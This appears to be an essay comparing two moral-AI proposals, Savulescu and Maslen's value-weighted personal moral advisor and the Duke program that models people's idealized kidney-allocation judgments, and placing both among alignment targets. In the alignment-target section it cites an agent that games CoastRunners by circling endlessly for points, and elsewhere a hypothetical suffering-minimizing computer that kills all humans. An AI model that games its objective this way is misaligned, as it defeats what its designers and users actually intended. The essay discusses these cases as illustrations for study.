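# Moral AI: Savulescu and Maslen's Personal Advisor and the Duke Program on Idealized Human Judgment

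## What the two proposals share, and where they stand among alignment targets

Moral AI is artificial intelligence that contains some model of human morality, usually to help people make better moral judgments. Two groups of researchers have made detailed proposals for it. Both groups start from people's existing moral judgments and values and try to remove the errors that commonly distort moral choices. Neither approach requires philosophers to agree on the right moral theory first.

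Savulescu and Maslen (2015), in *Moral enhancement and artificial intelligence*, proposed a personal advisor, software that would monitor physical and environmental conditions that affect a person's moral decisions, alert the person to biases, and recommend the course of action that fits the person's own moral values. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, developed the idea and called the software an artificial moral advisor. It tells a user which option best fits the moral values the user has given it.

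The other proposal comes from a program begun at Duke University by Jana Schaich Borg, a data scientist, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a philosopher, and Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist. They ask people which of two patients should get a kidney, fit statistical models to the answers, and try to predict the same people's idealized judgments, meaning what they would judge if they were informed, rational and impartial. Their book *Moral AI* (2024) is a broad survey of AI ethics. A review by Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education project at the University of Texas, lists chapters on safety, privacy, algorithmic bias and responsibility for self-driving cars, and only the sixth chapter discusses building human morality into a machine. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, by Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, describes the method more fully.

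### Falling short of one's own standards

A kidney transplant surgeon told Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg about a phone call he got at 3 a.m. A car crash had killed a kidney donor, and he had to choose which of his patients would receive the kidney. He had a few minutes, because the chance of a successful transplant was falling as the organ deteriorated. He was groggy, he had no time to look at the patients' charts, and presumably he liked some of them more than others.

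A hospital ethics committee meeting during the day would do better, though perhaps not by much. According to Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, committee members rarely have time to review all the relevant information, listen to some colleagues more readily than others, and are prone to groupthink. Errors in both settings come from ignorance, forgetfulness and inattention, confusion when many considerations conflict, strong emotion, and bias.

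Giubilini and Savulescu reach much the same diagnosis from smaller cases. Someone who cares about the environment throws a cup in the wrong bin because she does not know what it is made of. A shopper who wants free-range eggs goes by the picture on the box. Their one large case is from public health. Outbreaks of plague in Zaire and India in the 1990s led to military quarantines, while HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, which caused more illness and death, did not. They divide the failures into poor handling of information, judgments that go against the judge's own principles (as when racist intuitions distort the judgments of committed egalitarians), and failure to act on a judgment. They blame this last failure on weakness of will and bodily states such as low blood sugar. The Duke method models judgments, so it addresses weakness of will only indirectly, whereas Savulescu and Maslen's plan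 to monitor a person's physical condition is a more direct response.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg argue that ignorance, anger and prejudice lead to errors in moral judgment, not just to different judgments, because nearly everyone already treats these influences as faults. People, including many who deny that there are objective moral facts, cite them when criticizing the moral judgments of others but fail to apply the same test to themselves. Correcting for these influences therefore holds people to a standard they already accept.

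The argument is convincing for ignorance and exhaustion. After a night's sleep, the surgeon would very likely agree that he should have seen the charts. The argument is weaker for bias, because people disagree about what counts as a bias. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg include favoritism towards family and friends on their list, but many people consider some of that favoritism a duty. Giubilini and Savulescu let the user decide whether to instruct the advisor to give particular people priority.

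### Firth's ideal observer, and two changes to it

Both groups borrow their picture of error-free judgment from the philosopher Roderick Firth, who in 1952 offered a theory of what moral statements mean. On this theory, to call an act wrong is to say that an ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, for instance with disapproval. The observer is imaginary. Giubilini and Savulescu list its six traits:

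- It knows every non-ethical fact.
- It can picture and use all of those facts at once.
- It is disinterested, with no stake in the outcome.
- It is dispassionate.
- It is consistent.
- In every other respect it is a normal person.

Restricting the observer's knowledge to non-ethical facts keeps the account from being circular. If the observer had to know in advance which acts were wrong, or even which facts mattered morally, its reaction could not explain what wrongness is. Jonathan Harrison, an early critic, objected that no such observer exists. Giubilini and Savulescu agree that no human being fits the description, and they take that as a reason to build software that comes closer.

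Software cannot consider every fact, so it needs a way to select the ones that matter. The artificial moral advisor selects them using the user's values, which makes it an observer relative to the user. Firth's observer was absolute, meaning that its verdicts made no reference to anyone's particular outlook. The advisor's verdicts are always conditional, such as "if these are your principles, then you ought to eat at that restaurant." Two users with different principles may get opposite advice even when the software works properly for both.

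Savulescu and Maslen had already given the reason for wanting this when they wrote about moral enhancement, which means using technical means such as drugs or software to improve people's moral judgment or conduct. A common objection is that people cannot agree on what makes an action right, so moral enhancement has no agreed goal. Savulescu and Maslen replied that this is at most a problem for some biomedical interventions, because software fitted to each person preserves the variety of moral values.

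The Duke group instead weakens what an ideal observer's verdict is supposed to establish. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg require their observer to be informed, rational and impartial, which covers the errors on their list. Some ideal observer theorists hold that the observer's disapproval makes an act wrong. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg need only claim that its disapproval is evidence that the act is wrong, and they accept that an ideal observer could be mistaken. They therefore don't have to say that a judgment is right just because the computer predicts it. They still need a reason to trust this evidence, and they offer only that an ideal observer should know what is wrong if anyone does. This reason helps less when idealized judgments differ. Two surgeons might both be informed, clear-headed and fair, yet one might favor the younger patient and the other the patient who has waited longer.

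### The candidates for an alignment target

An alignment target is whatever should guide an AI system. The question of what it ought to be has a literature of its own, and the usual starting point is Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, who separated instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. Arranged by how far each departs from what people actually say and do, the main candidates are these:

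1. Instructions. The system does what its user tells it to do.
2. Actual preferences. It does what people's behavior shows they want.
3. Informed preferences. It does what a person would want if rational and informed.
4. Humanity's extrapolated wishes. It does what people would together want if they knew more, thought longer and were more like the people they wish to be.
5. A moral theory. It does what some theory, such as utilitarianism, says is right.

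Instructions can fail when a system follows them literally. Gabriel cites King Midas and an artificial agent that learned to maximize its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners by circling endlessly without finishing the race. Many researchers therefore try to align AI with the intention behind an instruction, though that intention can itself be misinformed or malicious.

One advantage of actual preferences is that there is data on them, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that alignment work on language models relies heavily on them. It also reports an emerging consensus that they are not enough. People want things that harm them, and some want to harm others. People who have had hard lives may want little because they have learned to expect little. Gabriel adds the technical difficulty that many different sets of goals would explain the same observed behavior. Behavior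 is also a poor guide to what people want in rare situations, such as emergencies. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) argues for looking deeper than preferences, because a preference depends on how a person currently understands the options, while a value is a criterion the person uses in choosing and does not hold merely as a means to something else.

Informed preferences remove mistakes of fact and reasoning, but somebody has to design the filter that does this. The filter can also let bad preferences through. Gabriel draws on David Hume's view that full information and good reasoning about means are compatible with any end, including cruel ones.

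In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed humanity's extrapolated wishes as an alignment target, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) cites it as the example of an approach that relies on ideal convergence between different outlooks, and contrasts it with social choice theory, which studies how to combine the views people actually hold into one decision. Yudkowsky's proposal depends on whether the extrapolated wishes would converge, and nobody can observe them to find out.

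Gabriel thinks it very unlikely that any current moral theory captures the whole truth. Even if one did, its supporters could not expect to persuade everyone else by evidence and argument. They would have to impose it, and imposing it through a powerful technology could become a form of domination.

The targets that developers state for their own models are near the top of the list. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the five values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care, with faithfulness to intent as the foundation. OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. OpenAI's *An updated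 Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* adds that models must also understand human values, so that they can use good judgment in situations their instructions do not cover. OpenAI's target is therefore mainly intent, with some values and fixed limits.

Savulescu and Maslen's advisor falls between actual and informed preferences. The user states their current moral values, and the software supplies the facts and calculation they lack. It does not correct these values, although surprising advice may lead the user to revise them. The advisor closely fits the "values" entry on Gabriel's list, in which the system does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it.

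The Duke group's idealized judgment goes further than informed preferences because it concerns what ought to happen, which can differ from what the person wants. The surgeon may want his favorite patient to have the kidney and still judge that another patient should get it. Idealized judgment also requires impartiality, which partly answers Hume's objection, since someone who is informed and rational but spiteful is not impartial. It is much less ambitious than Yudkowsky's proposal. The group wants to remove errors from the judgments people make now, without imagining how those people might grow or what humanity might one day agree on. When the group discusses combining individual models into models of whole populations, it means social choice, which does not require people to converge.

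### Advising and acting

Both groups wrote about advisors that leave the decision to a person. Treating their ideas as targets for a system that acts by itself extends what they proposed, and some of their arguments do not hold for such a system.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg are explicit that the doctor still has to decide. Suppose a surgeon favors patient A and consults a model trained on hundreds of his own earlier choices. If the model's output matches his choice, he has reason to be more confident; if not, he has reason to stop and think, and to call the ethics committee if there is time. The user of an artificial moral advisor is equally free to reject its advice, and Giubilini and Savulescu expect that doing so can teach him about his own principles. Someone who asks for utilitarian advice might be told to give half his income to charity, decide to give a third, and perhaps conclude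 that he is not a utilitarian. The software can then use his revised principles next time.

Gabriel points out that powerful systems may work too fast for anyone to direct them continuously, so they would have to make sound decisions by default. This is one reason to want a system that acts alone, but no user could then reject a wrong prediction before the system acts on it.

Giubilini and Savulescu's safeguards depend heavily on the user. They would program the advisor never to recommend killing or stealing, and they concede that this will occasionally be the wrong advice, for example when a theft would save someone from starving. They argue that users will know of the limitation and can decide for themselves, which leaves them no worse off than if they had no advisor. An autonomous system would have to recognize the exceptions itself, an ability that Giubilini and Savulescu leave to more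 sophisticated software in the future. The Duke group's modesty about its ideal observer also depends on having a person make the decision. The surgeon can treat a model's verdict as evidence and weigh it against information the model lacks. If the system simply carries out the verdict, the verdict determines what happens, whatever the system's designers think about the nature of wrongness.

The revised Model Spec addresses this point in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). OpenAI wants its models to consider how a user might respond to relevant information or to a chance to think longer. A model can point out, for instance, that the user may regret sending an angry email, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. Under that rule, a model could tell the surgeon which patient he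 would probably choose if he were rested and had read the charts, but it could not assign the kidney based on that prediction.

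## Savulescu and Maslen's personal moral advisor

Savulescu and Maslen's advisor exists only as a design. They call it weak moral AI, meaning software that gathers and processes data to help a person make moral decisions. Their proposal does not require strong moral AI, which would itself reason about morality at a human level.

### The parts of the system

Klincewicz (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement*, names four parts: a moral environment monitor, a moral prompter, a moral advisor and a moral observer.

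The monitor collects data about the user's body and surroundings. Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, say it would track factors such as lack of sleep, the time since the last meal, hormone levels, drugs, heat and noise. When conditions are bad, it alerts the user, who can put the decision off. Klincewicz instead describes the monitor as a source of morally relevant facts about the surroundings, and he objects that such facts about food matter little to someone who is desperately hungry. This objection probably doesn't apply to the proposal, because Savulescu and Maslen write in their abstract of monitoring factors that affect moral decision-making, and hunger is one of those factors.

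When the user faces a decision, the prompter asks them a set of questions, according to *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants* (O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer, 2022). These include whether the act would cross a line the user had promised not to cross, and whether the user expects to feel shame or remorse afterwards. The prompter can also suggest ways to avoid a bias. For example, it might remind someone choosing between job applicants to hide the applicants' gender where possible.

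The advisor recommends one of the available options based on the user's values. The observer records what the user does, and the system presumably uses this record to determine when to adjust its model of those values. O'Neill and colleagues also describe a moral organizer, which keeps track of the user's moral goals, suggests ways to meet them, and points out when the user has not yet done so.

### From weights to a recommendation

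Before the system gives any advice, the user chooses the values they hold from a long list and gives each value a weight between 0 and 1. Savulescu and Maslen suggest nine values to start with: the autonomy of others, benevolence, non-malevolence (not harming others), justice or fairness, legality, environmental protection, family and other significant relationships, keeping promises and fulfilling duties, and maximizing net utility (making sure that overall benefits outweigh drawbacks).

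When the user faces a choice, the system scores each option on each value. A score of 1 means that the option fully upholds the value, and -1 means that it fully compromises it. The weights then amplify or diminish the scores. The simplest way to read this procedure is as a weighted sum:

total for an option = sum over all values of (weight × score)

Savulescu and Maslen describe a user who cares strongly about not harming others, somewhat about the law and not at all about the environment, with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0. Suppose this user has found a document showing that their employer's product harms people. They can leak it, which is illegal but very likely to get the product withdrawn, or report the problem internally, which is legal but may achieve little. The scores here are invented.

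| Value | Weight | Leak the document | Report internally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-malevolence | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Legality | 0.5 | -1 | 1 |
| Environmental protection | 0 | any score | any score |
| Weighted total | | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The system recommends reporting internally. If *w* is the weight on legality, leaking scores 0.9 - *w* and reporting scores 0.1 + *w*, so the system would recommend leaking if *w* were below 0.4. Someone who cares slightly less about the law therefore gets the opposite advice, and few people could say confidently whether their weight on legality should be 0.5 or 0.35.

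Factual estimates can change the advice just as easily. If the managers would probably bury the report, reporting to them might score -0.2 for non-malevolence instead of 0.1. The total for that option then falls to 0.3, and leaking ranks first even though the user's values haven't changed.

A weighted sum also limits the kinds of morality a user can express. Any one value can subtract at most 1 from an option, so several other values together can always outweigh it. Someone who believes that breaking a promise is never permissible cannot enter that belief. The values also overlap, so a user who gives full weight to both non-malevolence and net utility counts the same injury twice.

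The system also adjusts the weights to match the user's conduct, for example when a user acts in a way that puts legality ahead of fairness. This is a problem for a design meant to help people who fall short of their own values. Suppose the employee leaks the document in a fit of anger and later regrets it. If the system then lowers the weight on legality to 0.3, it will recommend leaking in the next similar case. The software would need a way to tell a lapse from a change of mind, perhaps by asking the user before it changes a weight.

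Savulescu and Maslen distinguish passing states from settled values when they discuss warnings. High testosterone and lack of sleep make people more likely to give utilitarian answers, which are based only on total benefit and harm. The advisor can warn a user in either state that their current view of its advice may not match their more enduring principles. Klincewicz replies that the enduring principles may be wrong and the utilitarian answer right. That is possible, but an advisor that takes the user's settled values as its standard cannot determine whether those values are wrong.

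### Why use the user's own values?

Savulescu and Maslen argue that an advisor fitted to each user strengthens autonomy as well as preserving the variety of moral values. It prompts people to think about which values they accept, then helps them act on those values despite their psychological limitations.

They count this as an advantage over biomedical moral enhancement, such as using serotonin to reduce aggression or propranolol to reduce racial bias. Giubilini and Savulescu are more cautious and do not say the advisor is better overall. They argue that opponents of biomedical enhancement mostly object to the means, since nobody objects to making people more moral through education. An external device that people can choose not to use avoids most of these objections, so opponents would have to explain what is wrong with the device.

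Giubilini and Savulescu also discuss the bootstrapping problem. A person who takes a drug that changes their moral dispositions has to judge the results using the changed dispositions. Software is easier to assess because it is separate from the person judging it. They admit that this separation does not fully solve the problem, because users will judge the advice by the same values that produced it.

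Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, disputes the claim about autonomy. In Lara's view, autonomous people identify with their values after thinking about them, and have the self-control to act on them. A user of this system could choose weights without much thought and then accept a recommendation without understanding how it follows from them. Savulescu and Maslen acknowledge that the system might encourage deference more than "deeper reflection". Much would depend on what the software displays. A weighted sum is easy to show, and an employee who saw that the advice depended on a legality weight above 0.4 could consider whether legality should count that much.

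### What Giubilini and Savulescu added

Choosing numerical weights requires people to know what their values are. Giubilini and Savulescu point out that many people don't consciously endorse any moral theory. Their artificial moral advisor can instead ask what the user considers appropriate in various circumstances, store the answers and work out rules that fit them. When someone looks for a restaurant, it might ask whether animal welfare or fair trade matters to them, and apply the answer to later choices. It could also learn from the choices of people with similar values, or take a vegetarian partner's values into account when the user books dinner for two.

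*Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, a 2024 paper on personalized language models, criticizes both proposals for ignoring that people's values often change and that people do not always recognize their own values. This is too harsh. Savulescu and Maslen's system updates its weights, and Giubilini and Savulescu introduced questions because people may be unable to state their values. The criticism does apply to a user who answers the questions only once.

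Giubilini and Savulescu's version of the advisor can also rank all the options by how well they fit the user's standards, so the employee would see that leaking came a fairly close second. They would connect it to sensors, for instance in clothing, that detect emotional states likely to distort a decision. If low blood sugar was making someone aggressive, the advisor might suggest postponing a difficult conversation.

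Users could also choose a ready-made version, programmed by a Catholic expert or a utilitarian philosopher, for example. The Catholic version would help someone who wants to be a good Catholic but does not know which principles apply in a particular case. Ready-made versions also move some control from the user to the expert, who decides how to interpret the creed.

When advice seems wrong to the user, Giubilini and Savulescu want it to help the user reach reflective equilibrium, a state in which a person's general principles agree with their judgments about particular cases. People reach it by revising their principles, their judgments or both when the two conflict. In narrow reflective equilibrium they do this within one moral outlook, and in wide reflective equilibrium they also compare that outlook with its rivals.

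The utilitarian whose advisor tells him to give away half his income could make a narrow adjustment by settling on a third. He could make a wide one by adopting a milder view, on which people must do the most good they can only when the sacrifice is not too great. O'Neill and colleagues note that lowering one's standards this way might not be an improvement. Reflective equilibrium makes a person's views more coherent, but coherent views can still be bad.

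### Klincewicz's biased witness

Klincewicz mainly objects that an advisor tied to the user's values cannot do much for people whose values are the problem. He imagines John, a white American man who sees a police officer verbally abusing a Chinese person and does not report it. John grew up among racists and shares their views. More information might have helped if an unconscious bias had held him back, but John knows his reasons and endorses them.

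Klincewicz considers how John would respond to each part of the system. If the monitor reports that the victim is Chinese, John takes this as a reason to do nothing. If the prompter notifies him that the officer is breaking the law, he explains this away. Klincewicz compares this to the 1920 lynch mob in Duluth, Minnesota, which went ahead even though police officers had told it that lynching was illegal. John gives justice and benevolence full weight, so the advisor recommends reporting the officer, but he ignores the recommendation because he thinks Chinese people do not count in such situations. If the system then changes his weights because he failed to act, he protests that he cares a great deal about justice.

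In this story the advice is right and John disregards it. Worse, a system that learned his values by asking about particular cases might infer that he gives little weight to the interests of Chinese people and advise him accordingly. O'Neill and colleagues recognize this danger when they distinguish helping people follow their own values from making them morally better. Helping someone follow badly misguided values could make that person morally worse.

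One could answer that the advisor is for people with roughly sound values and need not reform racists. Klincewicz holds it to a higher standard because he wants moral enhancement to address the gap between modern technology and people's inherited moral psychology, a gap that some philosophers think could lead to ecological disaster or war. Savulescu and Maslen can hardly reject this standard, since they too present their proposal as a response to the pressing challenges of a globalized world.

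Klincewicz's alternative is a system that argues from moral theories. If John asked whether he should report the officer, it would say yes and give reasons. The argument would start from uncontroversial premises and a theory such as Kant's ethics, utilitarianism or John Rawls's theory of justice, perhaps whichever was closest to John's outlook. Klincewicz expects John to resist this as well. But John would at least have to face the conflict between his racism and these theories, and he might listen to a machine when he would not listen to a person. Klincewicz proposes to take advantage of the sometimes undeserved trust that people place in automated systems.

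This makes it harder for Klincewicz to answer the charge of paternalism. He argues that his system respects John's autonomy because it persuades him with reasons rather than coercing or manipulating him. But if John gives in because he overestimates machines, the reasons haven't persuaded him. Without that extra trust, John can reject the arguments as he rejected the advice, by denying that their premises apply to Chinese people. Klincewicz gives good grounds for thinking the personal advisor would fail with John, but much weaker grounds for thinking his own system would succeed.

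### Moral filters

Giubilini and Savulescu consider much the same objection as Klincewicz, that the advisor would work equally well for a saint and a psychopath. They were not replying to him; the journal accepted their paper in March 2016, and it does not cite him. They accept that adjusting one's principles in response to advice will not make a person more moral without a basic commitment to being moral, which many people lack.

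Their main remedy is a set of moral filters, which include the ban on recommending killing or stealing. A pool of moral experts would choose the filters, and no user could remove them. The filters would also restrict the values a user can enter.

These filters would do little about John. He has not asked for help with killing or stealing, and he does wrong by failing to act. A filter on values would not catch him either, because he enters justice and benevolence, which no expert would reject. A filter would have to govern what he means by justice, perhaps by requiring the system to score the same treatment of two people equally, regardless of their race. Then a system that learns from his answers would not adopt his prejudice, though he could still ignore its advice.

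Prompting John to reflect might not help either. The advice to report the officer conflicts with his judgment, and he can remove the conflict by giving up his prejudice or by deciding that justice covers fewer people than he had said. Giubilini and Savulescu hope that more advanced versions of the advisor will tell users what moral leaders chose in similar situations, and perhaps even become a "persuader". Their proposal would then be close to Klincewicz's.

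Filters do bring back an outside standard, but Giubilini and Savulescu defend them on political grounds. Liberal societies already enforce tolerance, mutual respect and the protection of life, even against people who reject these principles, without first settling whether morality is objective. Savulescu and Maslen had also written that common human morality "does require some objective standards". Their design was meant to work without agreement on a complete moral theory, and a short list of prohibitions is consistent with that aim.

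Keeping such a list both useful and neutral would be difficult. Filters that cover only killing and stealing miss most everyday wrongs. If they also cover discrimination, the experts have to decide what counts as discrimination, and many users will disagree with them. Even a ban on recommending killing isn't neutral, because it would prevent the utilitarian version from ever recommending voluntary euthanasia, which the Catholic version would never recommend anyway.

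Outside standards also enter through the scores. The employee decides how much non-malevolence matters, but somebody else designs the method that gives leaking a 0.9. In John's case, the advisor recommends reporting the officer only because its designers, not John, determine what upholds justice. O'Neill and colleagues argue that no such system can be fully personalized, because its designers make many choices that reflect their own values and users cannot fully reconstruct those choices. Developers could publish a list of filters for users to read and dispute, but a bias in the scoring would be much harder for users to notice, because it would look like a fact about the options.

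## The Duke method for predicting idealized moral judgments

Savulescu and Maslen ask users to state how much weight they give each of their values. The Duke group infers these weights from people's choices, then tries to predict how the weights would change if people knew more and were less confused or biased.

### Why neither theories nor raw cases are enough

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg begin with two older ways of putting morality into a computer. In the top-down approach, programmers choose general principles and the computer applies them to cases. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, a popular example, forbid a robot to injure a human or let one come to harm, so they do not determine what a robot should do when it can protect a victim only by injuring the attacker.

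Programming a computer with a moral theory raises other problems. A consequentialist computer, which would choose whatever has the best results for everyone, would have to know the long-run effects of every option. If its goal were to minimize suffering, it might kill all humans, since no one would be left to suffer. A computer that followed absolute rules would need less information, but most people reject a ban on lying that holds even when a lie would save a friend from an assassin. The philosopher W. D. Ross listed seven duties that can override one another, which is more plausible but gives the computer no way to resolve conflicts between them. The 2024 book, as quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, gives the example of a judge who cannot deny bail to prevent crime without harming the defendant's innocent family.

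The group's main objection to building a moral theory into an AI is that somebody has to pick the theory, and Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg see no good way to justify picking one over another.

The bottom-up approach uses no theory. Perhaps 1,000 people would each describe 100 moral problems in their own words and judge 100 problems that others had written. A neural network would then learn to predict the judgments from the text. Any word might matter, even "a" rather than "the", so the network would need an enormous amount of data. It also could not explain its predictions in terms that people would recognize as reasons.

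The objection about data has weakened since 2021. In *A vision for the co-evolution of human and artificial moral intelligence*, Schaich Borg cites a study in which human raters accepted 92% of the answers that an AI system called Delphi gave to ethical questions. The objection about reasons still holds, because a patient who does not get a kidney deserves to know why. A language model can write a justification on request, but the justification may not describe how the model reached its answer.

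The group's hybrid uses a short list of morally relevant categories, as a top-down system would, but the list comes from surveys. The group then uses machine learning to determine how much each category counts for a particular person. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that "supervised bottom-up" might be a more accurate name.

### Which features should count

The researchers start by asking the public, and eventually doctors and hospital administrators, an open-ended question about which features of patients should and should not influence who gets a kidney. They then edit the answers by clarifying vague ones, merging duplicates and adding features that ethicists consider important but that people might not think of in a few minutes. Because editing can introduce the researchers' own biases, they show the edited list to new participants, who can add or remove features. They may repeat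 this process several times.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg report these early results:

| View | Features |
|---|---|
| Most people accept | Urgency, time on the waiting list, chance of success, age, current health, life expectancy, quality of life after the transplant, smoking, alcohol and drug abuse |
| Most people reject | Race, gender, sexual orientation, religion, political beliefs, wealth, reliance on government assistance |
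| People dispute | Mental health, criminal record, number of children or elderly dependents |

Some of the accepted features may only stand in for others. For example, age might matter only because younger patients tend to live longer. The researchers would have to vary age and life expectancy separately to find out.

People can also think the same feature matters for different reasons. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public about kidney allocation. Most thought time on the waiting list was important. Some took it as a sign of urgency, some as a measure of how long the patient had suffered on dialysis, and others thought it fair to serve people in order. Better medical information about urgency could change how much waiting time matters to someone who takes it as a sign of urgency,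 but probably not to someone who cares about fairness.

### From choices to weights

People are better at naming relevant features than at saying how much each should count. Many of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed said their own strategy was closest to weighting features, but they could only rank the weights, not put numbers on them. The Duke group therefore uses preference elicitation, which infers what people value from their choices between options. Each question is a pairwise comparison of two patients, with some features favoring one and some the other.

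The number of possible comparisons grows exponentially with the number of features, so the researchers want to ask about only the most informative ones. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) questions whether that strategy is reliable when people are undecided or answer similar questions differently. The group's website let participants flip a coin instead of choosing. A coin flip can indicate that a person sees no significant difference between the patients, which a forced choice would hide.

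The researchers use the answers to fit an individual model, a statistical model that predicts one person's moral judgments. A standard choice is the Bradley–Terry rule. In its simplest form with weighted features, it is:

log-odds of choosing A over B = sum over all features of (weight × (A's value − B's value))

The odds are the probability of choosing A divided by the probability of choosing B, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. When the log-odds are zero, the two choices are equally likely.

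In an invented case, patient A would gain 10 more years of life than patient B, and B has 2 more dependents than A. The person's past choices imply a weight of 0.1 for each year and 0.4 for each dependent, so one dependent counts as much as four years.

log-odds = (0.1 × 10) − (0.4 × 2) = 0.2

probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^−0.2) ≈ 0.55

The model predicts that this person would choose A slightly more often than B. The arithmetic resembles that of Savulescu and Maslen's advisor, but the result predicts a choice, and the person never had to state a weight.

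In an interview for Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Can Artificial Intelligence Help Us Be More Moral?*, Sinnott-Armstrong said that an early conference demonstration worked "better than chance but not as well as we would have hoped." Later results are much better. In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) reported two studies in which they fitted a separate model to each of 55 people's choices about who should receive a kidney. Ordinary logistic models, which add up weighted features, correctly predicted about 90% of the choices held back for testing.

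However, a model can predict well and still misdescribe how a person thinks. Half of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed used thresholds or other non-linear rules. Some cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. If A has one dependent and B has three, such a person treats them as equal in this respect, and the probability of choosing A in the example rises to 0.73. Features also interact. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest that having many children might not count in a patient's favor if the patient had been convicted of child abuse.

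Cousins and colleagues therefore built models that first learn how a person transforms each feature and then combine the results. In one participant's model, years of life mattered only if the patient had no dependents. This model predicted 78% of the participant's choices, compared with 76% for a logistic model that did not capture the pattern. Across all participants, the two kinds of model were about equally accurate. Accuracy alone is therefore weak evidence that a model has found someone's reasons, which the group needs to correct the judgments.

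### A trial in a simulated kidney exchange

In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) applied an early version of the method to kidney exchanges, which serve patients whose willing donors have incompatible kidneys. If a husband cannot donate to his wife, and a sister cannot donate to her brother, the two donors may be able to swap recipients. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that produces the most transplants. When several sets tie, the standard algorithm picks one arbitrarily. Freedman and colleagues wanted to break these ties using people's moral judgments.

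The researchers asked 100 people online to name four attributes that an allocation policy ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Age was named 80 times as something to consider and 10 times as something to ignore. The question had used age as an example, which probably raised the first number. Health-related behavior, such as diet and drug use, came next (53 to 5), followed by general health (44 to 9). Dependents were far behind (18 to 5), so they kept only the top three attributes.

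Another 289 people then judged all 28 pairings of eight imaginary patients. The researchers pooled the answers and gave each patient a Bradley–Terry score. The predicted chance that someone picks one patient over another is the first patient's score divided by the sum of both scores. This is the same rule as before, except that the logarithm of the score replaces the weighted sum of features.

| Age | Alcohol before diagnosis | Other health | Score |
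|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 drink a month | No major problems | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | No major problems | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | No major problems | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | No major problems | 0.011 |
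| 70 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.003 |

A participant would choose the first patient over the second about 81% of the time. Freedman and colleagues point out that this does not mean saving the first is four times as important.

Their algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then chooses the solution with the highest total score among those that reach this number. A favored patient can therefore never displace two others. The researchers imposed this limit because they had not asked anyone to compare saving one patient with saving several.

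The researchers simulated five years of daily matching 20 times. Both algorithms matched about 62% of patients overall. The standard one matched every profile at about that rate, while the new one matched the top-ranked profile nearly twice as often as the bottom-ranked one. Almost all of the change was among pairs who are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. When the researchers replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order, the results barely changed.

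That last result should reassure anyone who doubts that moral weights can be measured precisely, at least where the weights only break ties, because an error would matter mainly if it changed the order of the patients. The trial left out much of the later method, though. It combined many people's judgments into a single population model without correcting them first. Freedman and colleagues called it a proof of concept and advised against using the weights in a real exchange. Among other things, they wanted the people making such judgments to be able to ask an expert about the prognosis for skin cancer in remission.

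### Predicting the corrected judgment

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want to correct for that kind of ignorance, as well as for bias and confusion. Bias looks easiest to correct. If participants do not know a patient's race, it cannot directly affect their choices, but it can still affect them indirectly through features that correlate with race, such as postal codes. The researchers would therefore compare how often the model favors otherwise similar black and white patients and adjust it if the rates differ. The system still needs data on race for this check, even though participants do not see it.

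To measure the effect of ignorance, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would give participants different amounts of information and see how their judgments change. If a judgment changes and the participant agrees that the new information is relevant, the later judgment is closer to the participant's real values. To measure the effect of confusion, they would vary the number of features in each comparison from three to nine. If a feature has a large weight only in the most complicated comparisons, the reason may be confusion, or the feature may really matter more in that context. They concede that these two explanations are hard to tell apart.

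Suppose that in the invented case, information about the support available to patients' families halves the weight on dependents, from 0.4 to 0.2. The log-odds become 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6, and the probability of choosing A rises from 0.55 to 0.65. The correction strengthens an existing preference for A. If the original weight had been 0.6, halving it would have reversed the preference, raising the probability of choosing A from 0.45 to 0.60.

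The difficulty is knowing how far to move the weight for a particular person. Researchers could give that person the information and ask again, but then they would be observing the informed judgment, with little left to predict. If they use the average change among other people, they have to assume this person would react the same way.

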